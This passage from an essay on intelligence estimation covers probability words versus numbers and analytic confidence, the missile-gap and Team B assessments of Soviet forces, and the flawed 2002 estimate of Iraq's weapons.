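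With either scale, analysts will find it hard to combine several judgments into one, as a composite question requires. Suppose a rival will deploy a new missile only if its engineers finish the design and its leaders then pay for production. American analysts judge that the engineers are "likely" to finish, and that if they do, the leaders are "likely" to pay. The chance of deployment could then be anywhere from about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55) to 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80), which could make it "unlikely", "roughly even chance" or "likely". If the analysts had written 75 percent for each step, anyone could calculate that the chance of deployment was about 56 percent.

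### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Both governments distinguish an event's likelihood from analytic confidence, which is a rating of how good a basis the analyst has for judging that likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

Friedman and his coauthors illustrate the difference between probability and confidence with two coins. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of coming up heads, and most people would say so with high confidence. If the second coin is bent and has never been tossed, an analyst who has no idea which side it favors should also say 50 percent, but with low confidence. Suppose each coin then comes up heads in eight of ten tosses. The estimate for the fair coin should hardly change, but the estimate for the bent coin should rise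 to 75 percent, assuming the analyst began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. An analyst who reports low confidence therefore tells a policymaker that new evidence could change the estimate considerably and may be worth waiting for.

Readers and analysts often confuse the two measures, partly because the same things affect both, such as the quality of the sources. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. But an analyst with low confidence can't sensibly say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because a poor basis for the judgment gives no grounds for near certainty.

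Agencies added to the confusion by adopting different criteria for confidence levels, because the 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Senior readers were also puzzled by sentences that gave both a confidence level and a likelihood, which the 2015 version forbids. The university's researchers still found disagreement about what the levels meant and noted that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

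A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's US presidential election reported that the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The assessment included a scale of likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments used none of them. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or only thought the evidence was weaker.

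### How readers interpret the words

An official scale is useful only if readers apply it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether readers do so in a study of 1,202 adults from Canada and the United States. Most participants first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent, and could look at it again before answering. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Some saw only the word, some the word followed by its range, and some only the range. All participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

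Among people who saw only the word, the median answer was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". People who saw the range in the sentence distinguished the two much better, and they did just as well without the word. Mandel and Irwin also gave some of the word-only group the scale without its numbers. Those people's best guesses were not significantly worse than the guesses of people who had seen the full scale, so printing the numbers in a separate table had done little good.

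The forecast's reference to "half" the civilians may have led some people to answer 50 percent, but the other groups read the same phrase and gave that answer much less often. Officials who work with such scales every day would probably do better than the general public. Still, David Budescu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with sentences from climate reports, and they later replicated the result in 24 countries. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers were in the sentence than when they had to consult a table.

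A judgment may also pass through several people before it reaches a decision-maker. Salmen (2021) had people retell messages along a chain. Messages that gave probabilities only in words became more distorted with each retelling, while distortion stayed constant in all the other formats.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

Even if every reader understood the words perfectly, analysts might lose information by choosing one of seven terms instead of a number. Friedman and his coauthors measured this loss with 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the intelligence community's research agency. The forecasts, which 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the probability range for the matching term and calculated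 how much less accurate it became.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. On the American scale, 60 percent is "likely", a range with a midpoint of 67.5 percent. If events with a 60 percent forecast happen 60 percent of the time, rounding those forecasts to the midpoint raises their average score from 0.240 to about 0.246, or 2.3 percent.

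The table shows how much the average score worsened for different groups. The three-category version corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The two-category version corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven terms of Directive 203 | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
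| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Best 2 percent | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages for the best forecasters are huge partly because their original scores were very low, so even a small loss of accuracy looks large. For most forecasters, using the seven terms made scores less than 1 percent worse. The results are therefore a much stronger argument against replacing a likelihood with a confidence level or "we judge" than against Directive 203's scale. The choice of ranges also matters, because the best forecasters' average score became 40 percent worse on a scale the National Intelligence Council had used. That scale had seven equal ranges, so a 1 percent chance and a 14 percent chance were both "remote".

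These figures probably understate how much is lost between analyst and reader. The researchers assumed that a reader would interpret "likely" as the midpoint of its range, but most of Mandel and Irwin's word-only readers did not. The forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study cannot show whether precision helps in forecasts made ten years ahead.

### The case against numbers

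Many intelligence officers think a number makes a judgment look more exact than it is. The British government gives this as its reason for preferring words, and the National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance except in the analyst's conviction. Critics of numbers worry that a policymaker who reads "70 percent" will think it comes from solid data, then take a risk too readily or stop looking for more information.

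*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support the proposed actions and more interested in gathering further information. Salmen, however, found that people were more likely to act on a message when it used numbers. Both findings may hold, because acting on a forecast is sometimes the cautious choice. They suggest that the effect of numbers depends on the decision.

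The evidence better supports another objection, that using numbers can make people more overconfident. This happened in the 2017 experiments when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially among those who were least accurate to begin with. Overconfidence is also common among officials. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 60 percent of the time, according to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*. Two minutes of training helped considerably. Officials who write only "we believe" can't discover that they are overconfident, because the phrase gives no probability to compare with outcomes.

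Words can mislead in other ways. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reported experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. This makes verbal probabilities awkward for intelligence analysts, who are not supposed to recommend policy. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people also used vague language strategically to persuade their readers.

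The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried stating uncertainty in numbers in 1976. Senior defense officials had complained about vague phrases, and General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the agency added a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but found the letters of little use. With so few replies, the survey may have overstated readers' enthusiasm. The agency dropped the letters and kept using percentages until at least August 1977. By 2015 it had reversed its policy and told analysts in an internal memorandum that the DIA "does not condone the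 use of probability percentages."

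## Estimates of Soviet strategic forces, from the missile gap to Team B

Between 1957 and 1961, American estimators gave specific numbers and dates for the growth of the Soviet missile force, and the numbers were far too high. During the 1960s their estimates were too low. In 1976 the government let a group of outside critics, who became known as Team B, compete with the estimators. This was the most famous trial of competitive analysis, in which separate teams draw rival conclusions from the same evidence. Some of each side's claims can now be checked against Soviet records.

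### The forecasts and the actual force

Estimates of when the Soviets would have ICBMs were close to the truth before the missile gap alarm began. From 1954 until March 1957, the estimators expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December, the estimators changed the expected date to about two years earlier.

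| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and as many as 500 missiles by mid-1961 | None in mid-1959, 4 in 1961 |
| August 1958 | 100 and then 500, at somewhat later dates | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 | 2 at the end of 1960, 4 in 1961 |
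| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 209 from 1963 to 1965 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time | 4 |

The forecast of 140 to 200 was at least 35 times too high, and even the corrected figure of September 1961 was more than double the actual number. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during these years, so the gap favored the Americans.

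Some of the early figures described what the Soviets could build if they tried, but readers took them as predictions. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that he now had an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do. The change lowered the estimates, but they were still far too high.

### What filled the gap in evidence

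The CIA and the other intelligence agencies had not found a single Soviet launch site away from the test range, so they based their February 1960 estimate almost entirely on careful reasoning about how many missiles a Soviet planner would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could almost certainly do severe damage to American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They doubted that the Soviets would build so many, because American bombers already in the air, submarines and aircraft carriers could still retaliate, and there was no sign of the crash program that such a force would require. They concluded that the Soviets wanted "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", for which 140 to 200 missiles seemed about right.

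Soviet boasts also influenced the estimates. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA researchers reviewed such statements and accepted the claim about mass production as fact, according to an agency history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

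The little evidence there was could support opposite conclusions. The Soviets stopped testing the missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had finished testing and begun to deploy it, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought they had run into technical problems. Howard Stoertz, the CIA officer who had reviewed the episode, recalled in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that by late 1959 he and his colleagues were convinced there was no crash program.

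Garthoff adds that estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case. They thought this prudent because an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to spend more on defense than it needed. They also rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to American forces. If the United States built more missiles because of an inflated estimate, the Soviets could respond by building more of their own.

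### The services' estimates and their interests

Air Force intelligence consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet missile force was a good reason to buy more of both. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. By August 1960 they expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200 and the CIA's figure was in between. In June 1961 the Air Force predicted up to 1,450 by mid-1966. In February 1960 the Air Force had also forecast 200 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1964, while the Army forecast 75.

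Bird and Bird write that the services' positions reflected their conviction that forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their shares of the defense budget. But budget interests do not explain the State Department's position. It had no missiles to buy, yet its intelligence chief favored the high end of the range in February 1960 because he thought the Soviets would find the extra effort worthwhile. The relative accuracy of the Army and the Navy also does not show that they were more objective, since low estimates served their budget interests.

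British intelligence is a useful comparison because it had no stake in the American budget and worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw evidence. Its estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the American ones, mainly because its analysts made different assumptions about the Soviet program. But for most of the period, its estimates of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Britain were poor. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change their views, so the British success with ICBMs probably didn't come from a generally better method.

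### What the satellites and Penkovsky changed

To show that the Soviets had no large hidden force, the agencies had to search almost everywhere such a force could be. U-2 aircraft could photograph only narrow strips of the country. In August 1960, the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They also knew better what to look for, because deployed sites closely resembled the launch areas at the test ranges. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lists five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Many suspected areas had none. The estimators concluded that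 in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. They estimated 10 to 25 launchers, which allowed for a few complexes they might have missed. The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev was bluffing and that very few ICBMs were operational. The June 1961 estimate still forecast up to 400 by mid-1964. Penkovsky's report was one man's account of what senior officers believed, and the agencies did not cut their figures sharply until they had the new photographs. The report then helped confirm what the photographs showed.

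### The underestimates of the 1960s

Even during the missile gap, the estimators underestimated how many of some other weapons the Soviets would build. In February 1960 they thought the Soviets would stop at about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles. By 1964 the Soviets had 709 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In the mid-1950s the estimators had expected the number of Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that.

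Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country's leaders think like one's own. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and called the rest "peripheral". Soviet planners faced American and allied nuclear forces near their borders and gave priority to weapons that could hit those forces.

After 1961, satellites let the agencies count existing ICBM launchers accurately, but photographs could not show how many more the Soviets intended to build. The Soviets passed the American total of about 1,000 silo-based ICBMs by the end of the 1960s and had roughly 1,400 by the mid-1970s. By the later account of Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, the estimators first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the American force. As the Soviets approached that number, the estimators thought them unlikely to exceed it by much, and after the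 Soviets did, the estimators doubted that they wanted decisive superiority.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber-base study, made underestimation a public issue in 1974 with a *Foreign Policy* article arguing that American forecasts of Soviet forces had systematically been too low. His argument challenged the view that exaggerated American fears drove the arms race. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, reports that the article provoked a broad debate among intelligence officials and that General Daniel Graham, the new head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, formally asked for action on the estimates' shortcomings.

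The estimators did not underestimate everything. From 1968 they insisted that the large Soviet SS-9 missile did not carry multiple warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and in 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the missile had MIRVs or soon would. Soviet records published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) list only single-warhead SS-9s.

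By 1974, when Wohlstetter published his criticism, the estimators were forecasting too much growth in Soviet warheads. That year they projected about 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads for the mid-1980s, while the Soviets planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and stay there. Critics trying to correct the earlier underestimates were therefore likely to make the new overestimate worse.

### How Team B came about

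The idea of an outside review dated back at least to 1966, when Henry Owen, a State Department official, suggested that a group of outside and inside experts reconsider Soviet capabilities and intentions. A White House aide dismissed it as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then at the budget office, recommended new centers for making estimates and more competition in interpreting evidence.

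The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent people from outside the agencies, made the request that led to Team B. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, wrote to President Ford that the estimates had been underrating Soviet progress and proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the intelligence director, asked the board to examine the estimate then in preparation before deciding what to do, and the agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him. Three board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, studied that estimate and found it weak. The board repeated its request in April 1976.

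By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford faced a challenge from hard-line Republicans who opposed his arms-control talks with Moscow. Bush agreed to the experiment, and by June he and the board had settled the rules. Three outside panels would study the evidence available to the agencies, one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one on Soviet air defenses and one on Soviet strategic objectives. The government analysts writing that year's regular estimate became known as Team A, although they held a wide range of views and covered a much broader subject than the panels did.

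Members of the advisory board helped choose the panelists. The selection for the objectives panel was openly one-sided. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says the panel's members were analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimators thought and, if so, to explain why the estimators had gone wrong, but no panel was asked to look for a good case that the objectives were more modest.

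Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led this panel. Its members included General Graham, who had by then left the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Their advisers included Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official and a leading critic of the arms talks, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sherman Kent was among those who briefed them. The panel had at most twelve weeks to study the material and write a report, which its members acknowledged was too little time.

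### The technical panels

The panel on accuracy had a question that evidence could eventually answer. An ICBM in a concrete silo is hard to destroy unless a warhead explodes close to it. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If R is the radius within which an explosion would destroy the silo, the chance that one reliable warhead destroys it is about:

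P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The square makes small differences in accuracy matter a lot. The table uses an invented R of 400 meters to compare three accuracy values for the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs, which the Soviets began to deploy in 1974.

| CEP | Source of the figure | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 meters | US estimate before the panel | 40% | 63% |
| 400 meters | US estimates after the panel | 50% | 75% |
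| 700 meters | Soviet records for two of the three missiles | 20% | 36% |

According to Podvig, the agencies at first disputed the panel's view that they had underestimated the missiles' accuracy, but from 1977 they generally assumed a circular error probable (CEP) of about 400 meters. The third type of missile had a CEP of about 650 meters. So the official estimate already overstated the danger from Soviet missiles before the panel challenged it, and the challenge made the overstatement worse.

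Podvig thinks this revision would have mattered little by itself. The larger error came after Soviet engineers began testing improved versions in October 1977. American analysts apparently mistook them for a generation they had expected in the early 1980s. They credited the improved versions with a CEP of 220 to 280 meters, while the Soviet military's figure was 350 to 400 meters. Estimators wrote in 1981 that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the American Minuteman missiles by aiming two warheads at each silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991.

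His data come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Soviet Communist Party leadership on the defense industry, and include results of individual test flights. Those flights covered about 6,300 kilometers, less than the distance to American missile bases, so the results need adjusting for that longer distance.

The panel on air defense, led by Charles Lerch, received much less public attention. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the public summary of a classified investigation, omits the panel's conclusions but reports that discussions with both technical panels involved a real exchange of views and that the panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". The committee was judging how the work was done rather than whether the answers were right, and the discussion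 of missile accuracy, which it considered productive, led to a worse estimate.

### Pipes's panel on Soviet objectives

Pipes and his colleagues concluded that the estimators had misunderstood why the Soviets were building so many weapons and had therefore consistently underrated the threat. They mainly blamed mirror-imaging. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and weapons as useful only for deterrence, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders did too. The panel argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, were pursuing superiority in every kind of force, and ultimately sought "global Soviet hegemony". It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

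The panel said analysts made this mistake because they relied on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources and neglected "soft" data such as Soviet military writings and political doctrine. They also examined each weapon program separately and missed the combined effect. Some members thought that civilian agencies toned down the military's warnings out of rivalry. The panel also suspected that analysts sometimes played down the buildup because of its implications for the arms talks, though it did not accuse them of writing conclusions on request.

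It is hard to measure how much the agencies changed their estimates in response to Team B. In December 1976 *The New York Times* carried the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but the Senate committee called this incorrect. The next year's estimate adopted language close to the panel's, including the judgment that the Soviets aimed to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". But the estimators had started to move in that direction earlier. The 1975 estimate contained more on Soviet intentions and gave dissenting agencies more space, and Pipes's panel acknowledged that the estimators had become "more realistic" over the previous two years.

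### Checking the panel's claims

In its most specific forecast, the panel predicted that the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had only 235, according to a Los Angeles Times article (1993). Air Force intelligence had argued that the Soviets might use the Backfire to attack the United States, while the CIA thought they would use it closer to home, as they eventually did.

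The warning about 1980 to 1983 was little more accurate. In those years Soviet ICBMs were not accurate enough to destroy most of the American ones. Soviet silos were also much weaker than the agencies believed. In 1979 only about a quarter of them could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and none was built to withstand more, while American estimates started at 5,000. An exchange of missiles would therefore have left the Soviets with far fewer weapons than either the panel's supporters or the official estimators feared.

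Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig finds that the modernization program of the 1970s mainly ensured that Soviet missiles could survive an attack and strike back. The Soviets spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, radiation-resistant electronics, and warning systems. They considered guided warheads that would have made their missiles much more accurate, but decided not to deploy them. Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War also denied having sought a first-strike force. Podvig attributes the steady buildup largely to the momentum of the arms industry.

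Defenders of Team B put more weight on doctrine. Wallop noted that Soviet military writers still treated nuclear war as winnable and rejected the American idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because both would be destroyed. Pipes defended the panel in a *Commentary* article, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The National Institute for Public Policy, a research group that supports strong nuclear forces, still credits the panel with correcting the CIA's mirror-imaging and thinks American analysts keep making the same mistakes.

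The defenders have a good case about method. Garthoff, who disagreed with Team B about Soviet aims, found too that mirror-imaging had spoiled earlier estimates. Soviet preparations to survive an attack are consistent with wanting to win a war if one began. But the panel also claimed that Soviet leaders thought they might soon be able to win a war and could then be less deterred than Americans from using nuclear weapons first. A doctrine about winning is weak evidence for that, since military staffs are supposed to plan for victory. The technical records are better evidence, and they show a force far from ready to disarm the United States.

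### The Senate's verdict and Pulcini's reassessment

The Senate committee decided not to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review legitimate and the panels' technical criticisms useful, but objected that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the result. That panel had also spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates, although Bush and the advisory board had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies had weakened their side by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous and articulate opponents. Then someone leaked a garbled, one-sided account of the dispute to the press.

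Three members of the subcommittee responsible for the report added separate views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the estimating process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had supplied more members of Team A than the CIA or the State Department.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the one-sided selection for Pipes's panel. He argued that it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with past estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. The comparison is only partly fair, because photographs had shown by 1962 that the doubters were right, while in 1976 nobody yet knew whether Pipes's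 panel was right about Soviet intentions.

Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two arguments without asking which was correct. He was right that a good procedure can produce a bad answer, as the work on missile accuracy shows. But even without access to Soviet records, the committee could see in 1978 that a panel with only one point of view was unlikely to notice evidence against that view.

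Pulcini does not dispute that the objectives panel was biased. She treats the exercise as the result of a dispute that had gone on since the 1960s, rather than an isolated attack by opponents of the arms talks. Officials under Johnson and Nixon had complained that the Office of National Estimates sought consensus too eagerly and said too little about Soviet intentions. Its isolation protected it from political pressure but also made it hard for outsiders to influence it. Colby replaced the office with individual officers in 1973, but this did not satisfy the critics. Pulcini finds that the panel's bias ended any chance of repeating the exercise, but that intelligence officials still considered adopting some of its methods, including more use of "soft" data.

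This account helps explain the request for outside review, but it does not show that the panel's conclusions were sound or settle whether a less partisan panel could have brought about the same changes.

### What competition needs in order to inform

A competition is most useful when the teams can be wrong in either direction. The advisory board already believed that the estimates were too low, and it helped choose panelists who agreed and asked them to make that case, so their success could only make the estimate more alarming. A third team, given the same evidence and asked to argue that Soviet aims were more limited, would have shown officials how much of the difference between the teams' conclusions came from the evidence and how much from the choice of panelists.

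A one-sided team can still help if readers know it is one-sided. A good advocate may find evidence that a committee has overlooked, and Pipes's panel did declare its starting point. But someone without a stake in the result has to compare the arguments. The Senate committee wanted panels to have a broader membership and closer supervision from whoever commissioned them. It also wanted estimators to state the assumptions and evidence behind each rival judgment, so that readers could see where the teams disagreed.

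The teams also need to answer the same question. Team A wrote a comprehensive estimate of Soviet strategic forces, while Pipes's panel mostly criticized earlier estimates, so a policymaker could not compare their forecasts. More evenly matched debaters would also have helped, because an official watching a junior analyst argue with Nitze could easily mistake seniority for better evidence.

Even a fair competition between teams of analysts cannot make up for missing evidence. In 1960 the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the Air Force had already offered competing forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, and all of them were too high. John F. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's figures in his presidential campaign. New photographs settled most of the dispute within a year. When such evidence might become available, the teams can agree beforehand on which findings would change their minds.

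They also have to make claims that later events can contradict. The Backfire forecast gave a number and a date, so anyone could check it in 1984. On Soviet objectives, the panel wrote that it was describing what the Russians were "striving for", without assessing their chances of success. A weak Soviet force could not disprove that claim, because the Soviets might have failed to get what they wanted.

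## The Iraq weapons estimate and the turn to structured techniques

In September 2002, as Congress debated going to war with Iraq, several senators asked for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate's later investigation, reports that the agencies had never written one devoted to the subject and had last assessed it jointly in December 2000. They wrote the new estimate in less than three weeks. The officers in charge drafted it largely from earlier papers, sent the draft to the agencies on September 23 and went through it with them two days later. The intelligence chiefs approved the text on October 1.

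In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. It also found no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpiles.

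Two official investigations examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, followed in 2005 with a report whose first chapter, *Case Study*, covers Iraq. Neither investigation found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, although the Senate committee postponed examining how officials had used the intelligence in public.

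### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to import high-strength aluminum alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear specialists, thought they were for artillery rockets.

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuges built with the tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq's centrifuge prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had four to five times the capacity of a machine built with one of these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 machines, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. The tubes also had exactly the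 same dimensions and alloy as those in the 81-millimeter rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The CIA grew more confident because conventional weapons specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center judged that the tubes' walls were too thick and the manufacturing tolerances too tight for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian model, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

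When the agencies met to coordinate the estimate, two more sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) on the tubes. Only the Department of Energy (DOE) and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A senior intelligence official later complained to the Silberman-Robb commission that the FBI "has the same vote as the DOE", even on a question about nuclear technology.

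Counting votes also hid a contradiction in the case for a revived nuclear program:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State | No | No | No |

Anyone who trusted Energy about the tubes and the CIA about the weakness of the other evidence would have agreed with State. The estimate attributed the conclusion to "most agencies" without showing that its supporters rejected each other's reasons. Energy's position was also weak. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which turned out to come from forged documents. Energy's representative later told the commission that, just before a war, the department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its program.

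Giving specialists more weight would have helped with the centrifuge question. But the Army center was also the government's designated expert on its part of the problem, and the CIA was misled when it deferred to the center. Someone also needed to check what the specialists knew.

### Curveball and the shared assumption

The judgment that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile factories. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let American officers question him. The service passed its notes to the DIA's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The officers there considered themselves a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his story technically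 plausible but could not check anything else about it.

Analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball's story. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to confirm the story. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again in the estimate. The CIA did not recall Curveball's own reports as fabrications until May 2004.

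Analysts were ready to believe such stories partly because they had discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was much bigger than any intelligence service had thought. They now treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, and dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

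The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "group think" and found that nobody had used the available methods for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a devil's advocate. The officers in charge had also skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council thought they would only have been "an amen chorus". The term "group think" fits the general belief that Iraq had banned weapons, but agencies did disagree on some details. The Air Force, for example, doubted that Iraq was developing its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, and the committee thought the Air Force's view fit the evidence better than the majority's.

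### Assumptions carried over from earlier estimates

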